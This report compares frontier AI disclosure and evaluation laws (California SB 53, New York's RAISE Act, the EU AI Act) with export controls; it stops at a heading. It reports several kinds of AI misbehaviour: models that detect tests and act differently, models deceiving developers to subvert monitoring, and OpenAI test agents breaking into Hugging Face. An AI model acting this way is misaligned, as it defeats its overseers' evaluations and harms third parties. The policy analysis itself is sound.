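# Monitoring, evaluation and disclosure rules for frontier AI models, and how they compare with export controls

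## Background: frontier models, their risks and two kinds of control

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can write software, answer scientific questions, summarise documents and operate a computer. A small number of companies make such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2022, governments have tried to manage the dangers of these models with two kinds of rules. Some require developers to test their models, report what they find and let outsiders check. Others restrict who may obtain the models, or the specialised chips that train them.

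There is no settled definition of a frontier model. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several competing ones. One compares a model with the best models now available, another adds a test of danger to public safety, and a third, common in statutes, measures the computation used in training. Some sceptics consider the term hype. When a definition compares a model with its rivals, the set of models it covers changes every few months. This suits researchers better than courts, which partly explains why legislators chose a numerical measure.

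### From the training run to the public

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text and other data. In the second stage, pre-training, the model learns patterns from that data, mostly by predicting the next fragment of text. Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. It produces a base model, stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model.

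In post-training, the developer trains the base model further on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The model learns to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and reason at length before it answers. Engineers then add web access, filters that block harmful content, and "scaffolding" software that turns the model into an agent able to plan and act over many steps. After that, the company deploys the system, monitors how it performs and updates it.

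Developers release models publicly in one of two ways. They can keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a website or programming interface, or they can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Before either happens, the company's own staff often use the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes this internal use as upstream of release, because a company that speeds up its research with its best model is shaping its next products through choices that no outsider can examine. The extent of internal use is hard to establish. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, reports a significant information gap about how companies arrange it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the gap remained.

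### Four routes to harm

Harm can start at several points along this path. Customer misuse starts at release. Criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the expert report, and underground marketplaces sell packaged AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs. There is less evidence about weapons. Several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices build a weapon, but this reflects their uncertainty more than any known plot. The developer keeps some control over customer misuse because requests pass through its servers, where it can filter and log them, and it can close the customer's account.

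That control ends if someone steals the model or a rival state builds a comparable one. Weights are worth stealing as soon as they exist, well before release, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the filters and account checks. Training a stolen model to stop refusing requests also takes little computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning, a short bout of further training, at typically under 1% of the computation of pre-training. Instead of stealing a model, a state can buy chips and train its own, or it can use distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot directly make the student better than the best existing models, but it spreads ability quickly, even when the teacher's weights stay secret.

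Accidents and unwanted behaviour can happen inside the developer without any customer or attacker being involved. An agent with access to a company's code and computers might destroy data, get out of a test environment or pursue an aim that nobody gave it. Developers also worry about models that improve their successors faster than people can supervise. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that fully automating that process, with no human oversight, is something to avoid. All of this can happen before the public has heard of the model, so a rule that takes effect at release would be too late to prevent it.

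Open-weight release is a separate route by which a model can spread, because the developer cannot undo it. Once the file is public, criminals and rival states can get it without theft. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of governing models while they are in use and found that fine-tuning removes enforcement measures built into the model. Controls on the hosting platform can survive, but they do not apply to someone who runs the model on private hardware. Many people favour open weights because they let outside researchers study and adapt a model.

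The expert report also covers wider harms, such as damage to employment, which frontier rules mostly don't address. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that these rules tend to supplement older law in fields like housing and consumer protection, and target harms that only the strongest models could cause.

### Controls that produce information and controls that deny access

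Evaluation, monitoring, disclosure and audit all produce information. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Monitoring is ongoing observation of the model and its developer. Disclosure is the reporting of results to an authority or the public. An audit is an independent check of the developer's claims against a stated standard.

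Monitoring, evaluation and disclosure rules reduce harm only if a test detects a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard, the finding reaches somebody with the power to act, and that person acts. The developer might add a safeguard or delay a release, a customer might go elsewhere, or a regulator might investigate. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* bases its argument on this mechanism. Companies often make real improvements when problems with a public product become visible, but internal use does not face that pressure.

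The process can fail at any step. According to the AAP release, some models can now tell when they are being tested and behave differently, so a clean result may be weak evidence of safety. Even a correct result may reach only people who have a commercial reason to ignore it.

Export controls and licences work by denial. A government forbids a transfer unless it has given permission. Chip controls are intended to keep foreign buyers from getting enough chips to train a strong model or run one at scale, and so from gaining the military or criminal abilities that the government fears. Controls on model weights are more direct, because the weights themselves provide those abilities. Licensing can also apply domestically. A draft AI law that the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences circulated in 2023 included a "Negative List" of kinds of models that would need government permission before deployment.

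Denial has the major advantage of not requiring its target's cooperation, but it works only if the controlled item is scarce and necessary. Caputo points out that US chip controls assume that AI capability comes from scale, and that they would lose their purpose if better algorithms or more data became the main source of progress. The controls also do not address misuse by domestic customers or accidents in American laboratories.

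In practice the two kinds of control depend on each other. A developer that withholds a model after a bad test result is using information to deny access, and a government that wants to require licenses only for dangerous models must first find out which ones they are.

### Training compute and its legal thresholds

Rules about frontier models usually identify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of a leading AI chip of 2023, would need more than 300 years to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need about twelve days, and about four months to reach 10^26. Real runs take longer because chips rarely work at full speed.

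Both figures have become legal thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report models above 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the same threshold was also used in an export rule issued that month and in California's disclosure law for frontier developers.

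Compute has advantages as a trigger. A developer can estimate it before training begins, so a threshold can prompt a risk assessment before there is a model to steal or misuse. A threshold also spares small firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimated that only a few companies could manage frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. The research group Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models above 10^25 by mid-2025, from GPT-4 at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 to xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26. But outsiders' counts are imprecise. Where Epoch AI had to infer compute from test scores, its method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it could not tell whether another 22 models were above or below the threshold. A regulator without access to the developer's records would have the same difficulty.

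A deeper problem is that a model's training compute does not measure its risk, as two OpenAI models illustrate. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, some months after GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train but did better on useful tasks like coding and search. The improvement came from post-training, which follows the main training run, or pre-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New methods for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in written steps, then made post-training so productive that a developer could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could replace $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training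 with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

Counting post-training too would not do much to fix this, because the total has also shrunk, from $202 million to $22 million. Applying the same ratio to Epoch AI's low-precision estimate for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, gives about 7 × 10^24 FLOP for a model of equal performance, which is below even the European threshold. The model is hypothetical and Epoch AI calls its tenfold figure rough, but the downward direction is clear enough.

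*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that more efficient methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow end, what took 10^26 FLOP takes about 10^25 two years later. At the fast end, it takes less than 2 × 10^24 after one year. A threshold meant to catch dangerous models must therefore come down over time. But the number of models above any fixed threshold keeps growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with the numbers or raise the threshold. A legislator who picks a single figure therefore has to choose between missing dangerous models and regulating many ordinary ones.

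Developers can also skip the extra training and use more compute when the model answers, by sampling many attempts or letting it reason for longer. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass would take perhaps 10^24 in one that uses more compute to answer. The thresholds do not count this additional compute.

By late 2026 there was a clear gap between the legal compute threshold and the actual frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

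Pachocki has proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It captures efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. But it does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) observes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so it misses improvements made that way. In Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, reported by IT之家, GPT-4o and o1 have a loss of about 0.904 and o3 has 0.902, which is practically the same, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

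The main training run still matters. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and compute investments. Ansari seems right that a compute threshold is a useful first screen for models that need closer examination, but cannot replace that examination.

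### Safety frameworks before the law

Developers began writing rules for examining their models more closely before any statute required it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the history. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to produce one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had produced one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

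Most frameworks have an if-then form. The company names a dangerous ability, tests for it, and states what it will do if a model reaches a set threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI set two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model at High needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them even during development, so the framework also addresses accidents inside the company.

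Fewer companies made the more demanding commitments. All twelve described safeguards for deployed models, and eleven described protection of the weights against theft. Nine set out conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development. Seven committed to testing that brings out a model's full abilities, without which a model can easily appear to be below a threshold it has reached. Every company kept the right to revise its policy and decided for itself whether it had reached its thresholds.

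Legislators then adopted this approach. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes such thresholds. The code of practice under the EU AI Act commits its signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

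## California's disclosure law for frontier developers

Senate Bill 53 is California's second attempt at a law on frontier models. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote both bills. The first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, even though OpenAI's leaders opposed it and eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical". It was much more demanding than SB 53, the current law. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, SB 1047 would have required developers to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, undergo yearly outside audits of their safety practices, and maintain a kill switch.

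Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". He asked a group of experts to advise the state, and a year later he signed Wiener's narrower replacement, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish their safety plans, follow them, and report certain incidents to the state. It does not require audits or a kill switch.

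### Who the law covers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. The threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations, including those the developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by moving computation from pre-training to post-training. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

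Large developers have heavier duties. A start-up with an expensive training run and little revenue must still publish a short report on its model and notify the state of serious incidents, but only large developers face the statute's civil penalties.

The compute test may already miss some of the most advanced models. If Kaplan's statement about the compute behind Anthropic's 2026 models includes post-training, most of them are not frontier models under California law. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had ever started training a model above the compute threshold, but it would not have to publish release reports for the smaller models, and the statute only encourages companies to report incidents involving them. Newsom's complaint about SB 1047 therefore applies to SB 53 too. The legislature foresaw this problem and ordered the state's Department of Technology to recommend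 changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, though only the legislature can adopt them.

The law focuses on "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

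### What developers must publish

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. Several come from the voluntary policies of 2023 to 2025: the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards tied to those thresholds, and the protection of unreleased model weights against theft. Others deal with how the company runs itself, such as using outside assessors, responding to incidents and ensuring that staff follow the framework. The company must also explain how it manages the risk from its internal use of a model, including the risk that the model evades human oversight.

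The bill requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but an analysis for the California Assembly noted that it sets no particular standards for doing so. A company can therefore comply even if it sets its danger threshold very high. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

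Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, the report covers the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

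These duties leave developers considerable discretion. They can summarize their tests without giving outsiders enough detail to repeat them. If no third party helped evaluate a model, they can say so. They may publish the transparency report on the same day as the model, which leaves outsiders no time to object before release. A model that a company uses only on its own projects needs no report, because release means making the model available to others.

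### What goes to the state in confidence

Large developers must separately send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months unless they tell the office in writing that they will follow another reasonable schedule. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries, and the public cannot get them through a records request.

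California was slow to set up its reporting system. According to *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a Mondaq guide for company lawyers, the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) had not yet released the official system in early 2026, and its website offered only contact details. The Cal OES page for the California Cybersecurity Integration Center now takes both incident reports and developers' summaries of their risk assessments for internal model use.

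Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Members of the public can also file reports. The statute does not define "discover", so Mondaq's guide advises companies to decide for themselves what it means.

The definition of the incident matters more than the deadline. Four kinds of event qualify:

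- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

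If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model and nobody had yet been harmed, the law would not require the company to report the theft. Nor would the company have to report an agent that escaped its control, injured no one and caused less than a billion dollars in property damage, unless the incident also met the deception test. Three of the law's four definitions of a reportable incident require harm, so the reporting system will collect accidents that everyone has already noticed and miss most of the near misses that might have warned of them.

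### Whistleblowers, redactions and fines

Employees are an important source of information because so much stays confidential. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over the matter if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the disclosure law. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it.

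Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any who are accused in the report. An employee who sues must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

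Critics think amendments made in the bill's last weeks severely weakened its whistleblower protections. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that the amendments excluded most people who work for AI companies and protected reports about only four kinds of incident, three of which require that somebody has already died or been injured. The first criticism is correct, since an engineer who trains models and happens to learn of a danger is not covered. The second seems to misread the statute, which uses the four kinds of incident to define which jobs are covered. Covered employees may report a wider range of problems, including any breach of the disclosure duties. Other staff can still report violations under California's general whistleblower statute, which the law preserves, but they have less protection when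 the danger breaks no rule.

Developers may redact their published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The statute does not assign anyone to check whether a claimed trade secret is genuine, and it sets out no procedure for the state to request the missing text. *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*, in the San Francisco Public Press, asks whether California chose "trust but verify" or just "trust". For redactions, the law is closer to "trust", unless the attorney general obtains the original in an investigation.

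Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance, or does not follow its own framework. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, one maximum fine would be about 0.2% of annual revenue. Fines for several violations could add up to more, but the publicity of a lawsuit is probably a greater threat to the biggest developers.

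### The first year

For companies that already had safety frameworks, the main change in January 2026 was that they could be fined for breaking their promises, where previously they had risked only some embarrassment.

The law's first public test came within six weeks. In early February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's framework, which requires special safeguards to prevent models at that level from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework because the group saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before release.

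OpenAI replied that these safeguards are necessary only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had included this interpretation in the model's safety report, while conceding that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Its staff had judged from proxy tests that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, although OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

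The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the dispute has no official answer. OpenAI's framework named a danger, a level and a set of safeguards clearly enough for an outside group to check a release against it, which is more than most industries publish. But the accusation depended on the meaning of one condition that OpenAI had written. SB 53 excuses a wrong statement about compliance if the company made it reasonably and in good faith. It has no such excuse for breaking the framework itself, so in a lawsuit a court would have to decide what the condition meant.

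Outsiders know much less about the confidential duties. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, an official of the Office of Emergency Services said that OpenAI's most serious incident of the summer, in which its test agents broke into the AI hosting platform Hugging Face, "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the same hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." From 1 January 2027 the office must produce an anonymised, aggregated report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Until then, the public has no official figure for how many reports have come in.

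Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, while his office continued to monitor the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI on grounds of public nuisance and under the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

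Bonta's accusations overlap with what SB 53 forbids. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The older laws cited in its caption support a request for court orders that would change how the company works, whereas the only sanction in SB 53's disclosure chapter is a fine. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. If Bonta is right about the subpoenas, the state is struggling to get information from a company even with subpoenas, and SB 53 requires much less than they do.

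In August OpenAI, which had earlier raised concerns about SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, describes the request as a break with the assumption that businesses always prefer fewer rules. OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor their models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). An incident rule along these lines would no longer require that someone be hurt. The company also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

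### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act was originally stricter than SB 53 but was amended to be closer to it. The original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. It also covered events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, such as the theft or escape of a model, even if nobody was harmed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The maximum penalty for a first violation is now $1 million.

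New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to the risk-management publisher IRMI. For large developers, the amendment replaced a compute test with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and the threshold is $500 million, as in California. These companies must publish frameworks much as they do in California.

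New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but the practical difference may be smaller. Hochul's signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), describes the 72 hours as starting when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. California's 15 days start at discovery. A company that investigates for three weeks before reaching a conclusion could meet New York's deadline and miss California's, at least on a strict reading of "discover".

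New York's more important addition is a regulator. Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, it must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services giving its identity, contact details and, if privately or closely held, its ownership. It also pays a share of the department's costs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Registration has already opened. A new office in the department will run the scheme and can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it shares enforcement with the state's attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk. California has no equivalent office. Its emergency agency collects reports, its Department of Technology makes recommendations, and its attorney general sues. An office that knows who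 the developers are and has a budget to study them should more easily notice a missing report.

### Disclosure as a first step, and its limits

Senator Scott Wiener's office defended SB 53 as a way to turn voluntary commitments into law and create a level playing field. Testing and safeguards cost money and can delay a release, so without a legal duty, a company that keeps its promises is at a disadvantage to a less careful rival. The law reduces that disadvantage at little expense, because the big developers were already writing frameworks and system cards, and smaller ones have little to do. It also suits a field where the tests change every few months. A company can revise its framework at any time, but if the legislature had written a list of required evaluations into the statute in 2025, some would now be obsolete.

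The law may also help the government learn what a stricter law should contain, because it is difficult to write good rules for audits or testing without knowing what companies already do. The legislature found in SB 53 that some developers were not reporting consistently or fully enough. Newsom offered the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York's amendments show that it has had some influence.

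Critics of SB 53 answer that each developer writes the standard by which the state will judge it. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described the law's minimum requirement as basically adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. Companies therefore have an incentive to be vague, since a precise promise can lead to a fine and a vague one probably can't. They can also lower their own standards. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points, KQED reports. SB 53 allows such changes as long as the company publishes them with a justification within 30 days. The law does not require the justification to be a good one, though public embarrassment may restrain companies.

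SB 1047's supporters think outside audits would have made up for much of this, since an auditor could see what a summary leaves out. Wiener believes the vetoed bill would also have covered the Hugging Face incident, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that it would have moved state policy forward by about two years. Nobody can test these claims, and an audit might not have found the flaw the agents used. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna do not regret signing the 2024 letter, and Khanna still thinks regulation belongs at the federal level. States have started to return to the idea of audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Wiener predicted in February 2026 that audit provisions could come back under California's next governor. Newsom himself approved two bills on AI auditing in September.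 Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the state could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework". Illinois had already made annual audits compulsory from 2028 in a law signed in July.

Even the light approach faces legal risk. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. Separately, SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the law violates its First Amendment right to free speech. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, legal experts fear that an appeals court ruling could be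 broad enough to nullify other transparency laws, even if SpaceXAI loses.

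## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

California relies mostly on what developers report about themselves. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, also lets a regulator check what they report. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission (the EU's executive body), can demand a company's documents, test its model and, in a serious case, require the company to withdraw the model from the European market. It supervises companies that supply a model in the EU, including American and Chinese ones.

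Most of the Act deals with AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants. A separate chapter deals with general-purpose AI models, which are the models inside such products and can perform many different tasks. The companies that supply these models are called providers. Their duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began, such as GPT-4.5. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

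### Duties of every provider

Article 53, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives every provider four main duties:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, with the results, and hand it to the AI Office or a national authority on request;
- give companies that build the model into their products enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
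- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of having their work mined for data;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Only the summary of training content has to be public. Authorities must keep the other information they receive confidential, including trade secrets. A provider that publishes its model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare technical documentation for authorities or for developers who build on the model, but still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. This exception does not cover models that pose systemic risk.

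These duties concern copyright and ordinary product development more than catastrophic risk. They matter for safety mainly because they require a company to have its test results on file before anyone asks for them.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Article 55 gives the provider of such a model four further duties, which Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises. The provider must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests (organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse it). It must also assess and reduce the risks, document serious incidents and report them to the authorities, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Separately, a provider must notify the Commission when it knows that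 it is developing such a model, so the AI Office should learn of the model before the public does.

The Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, gives examples of the risks the Commission has in mind: incidents involving nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological material, AI that escapes human control, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, and damage to fundamental rights. These cover a much wider range than California's "catastrophic risk".

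The bigger difference is that the EU requires companies to reduce risk. A company with a weak plan can comply with SB 53 by describing the plan honestly and following it, but the same company could be breaking the law in Europe. The EU rules' wider scope also seems to affect incident reports. California's emergency office decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet its reporting threshold, while OpenAI notified the EU of it under the AI Act, according to a Euractiv headline. It is less clear whether the Act fully covers a model that its developer is still testing.

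### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not explain how much testing is enough or how low a risk must be. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted the Code in consultation with companies and others. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to providers of systemic-risk models.

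Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that does not sign must show by "alternative adequate means" that it complies with the law, and the Commission judges whether those means are adequate. Signatories get a simpler way to prove compliance, though following the Code is not conclusive proof. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), a policy analysis published before the enforcement powers began, reports that in its guidelines the Commission promises signatories more trust and warns other companies to expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine.

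The Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories in April 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and many smaller firms. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed. The non-signatories include some of the best-known publishers of open-weight models, which are the hardest to withdraw after release.

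#### What the safety chapter requires

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) centers on a safety framework, much like the ones companies already had. Signatories must set risk tiers, justify the level of risk they consider acceptable, and describe the safeguards they would need at each tier. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached, and the estimate can be a range or a probability distribution. Few of the voluntary policies of 2023 included anything similar, and these estimates give the AI Office some warning of higher-risk models.

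Before releasing a model, the company identifies its systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. During development and after release, it runs lighter evaluations, often automated, at trigger points it has chosen in advance, such as an amount of training compute or a change in who can use the model. A bad result should lead to a fuller assessment. This continuous duty also applies before release, while only the developer is using the model.

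Signatories give the AI Office their full, unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, whereas Californian officials see only what the public sees unless they obtain the rest in an investigation. A signatory must confirm its framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. A company that used all the time allowed could leave the AI Office only about one week to read a new framework before the release.

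Companies must review their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if something has undermined them. A near miss can justify an early review if it suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable. California's reporting system would not cover most such near misses.

The company still decides what risk is acceptable, so the main complaint about SB 53 partly applies to the Code as well. But the framework must be "state of the art", a standard that rises as others improve, and the company has to defend its choices to an official who has read the whole framework.

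#### External evaluators and "appropriate" access

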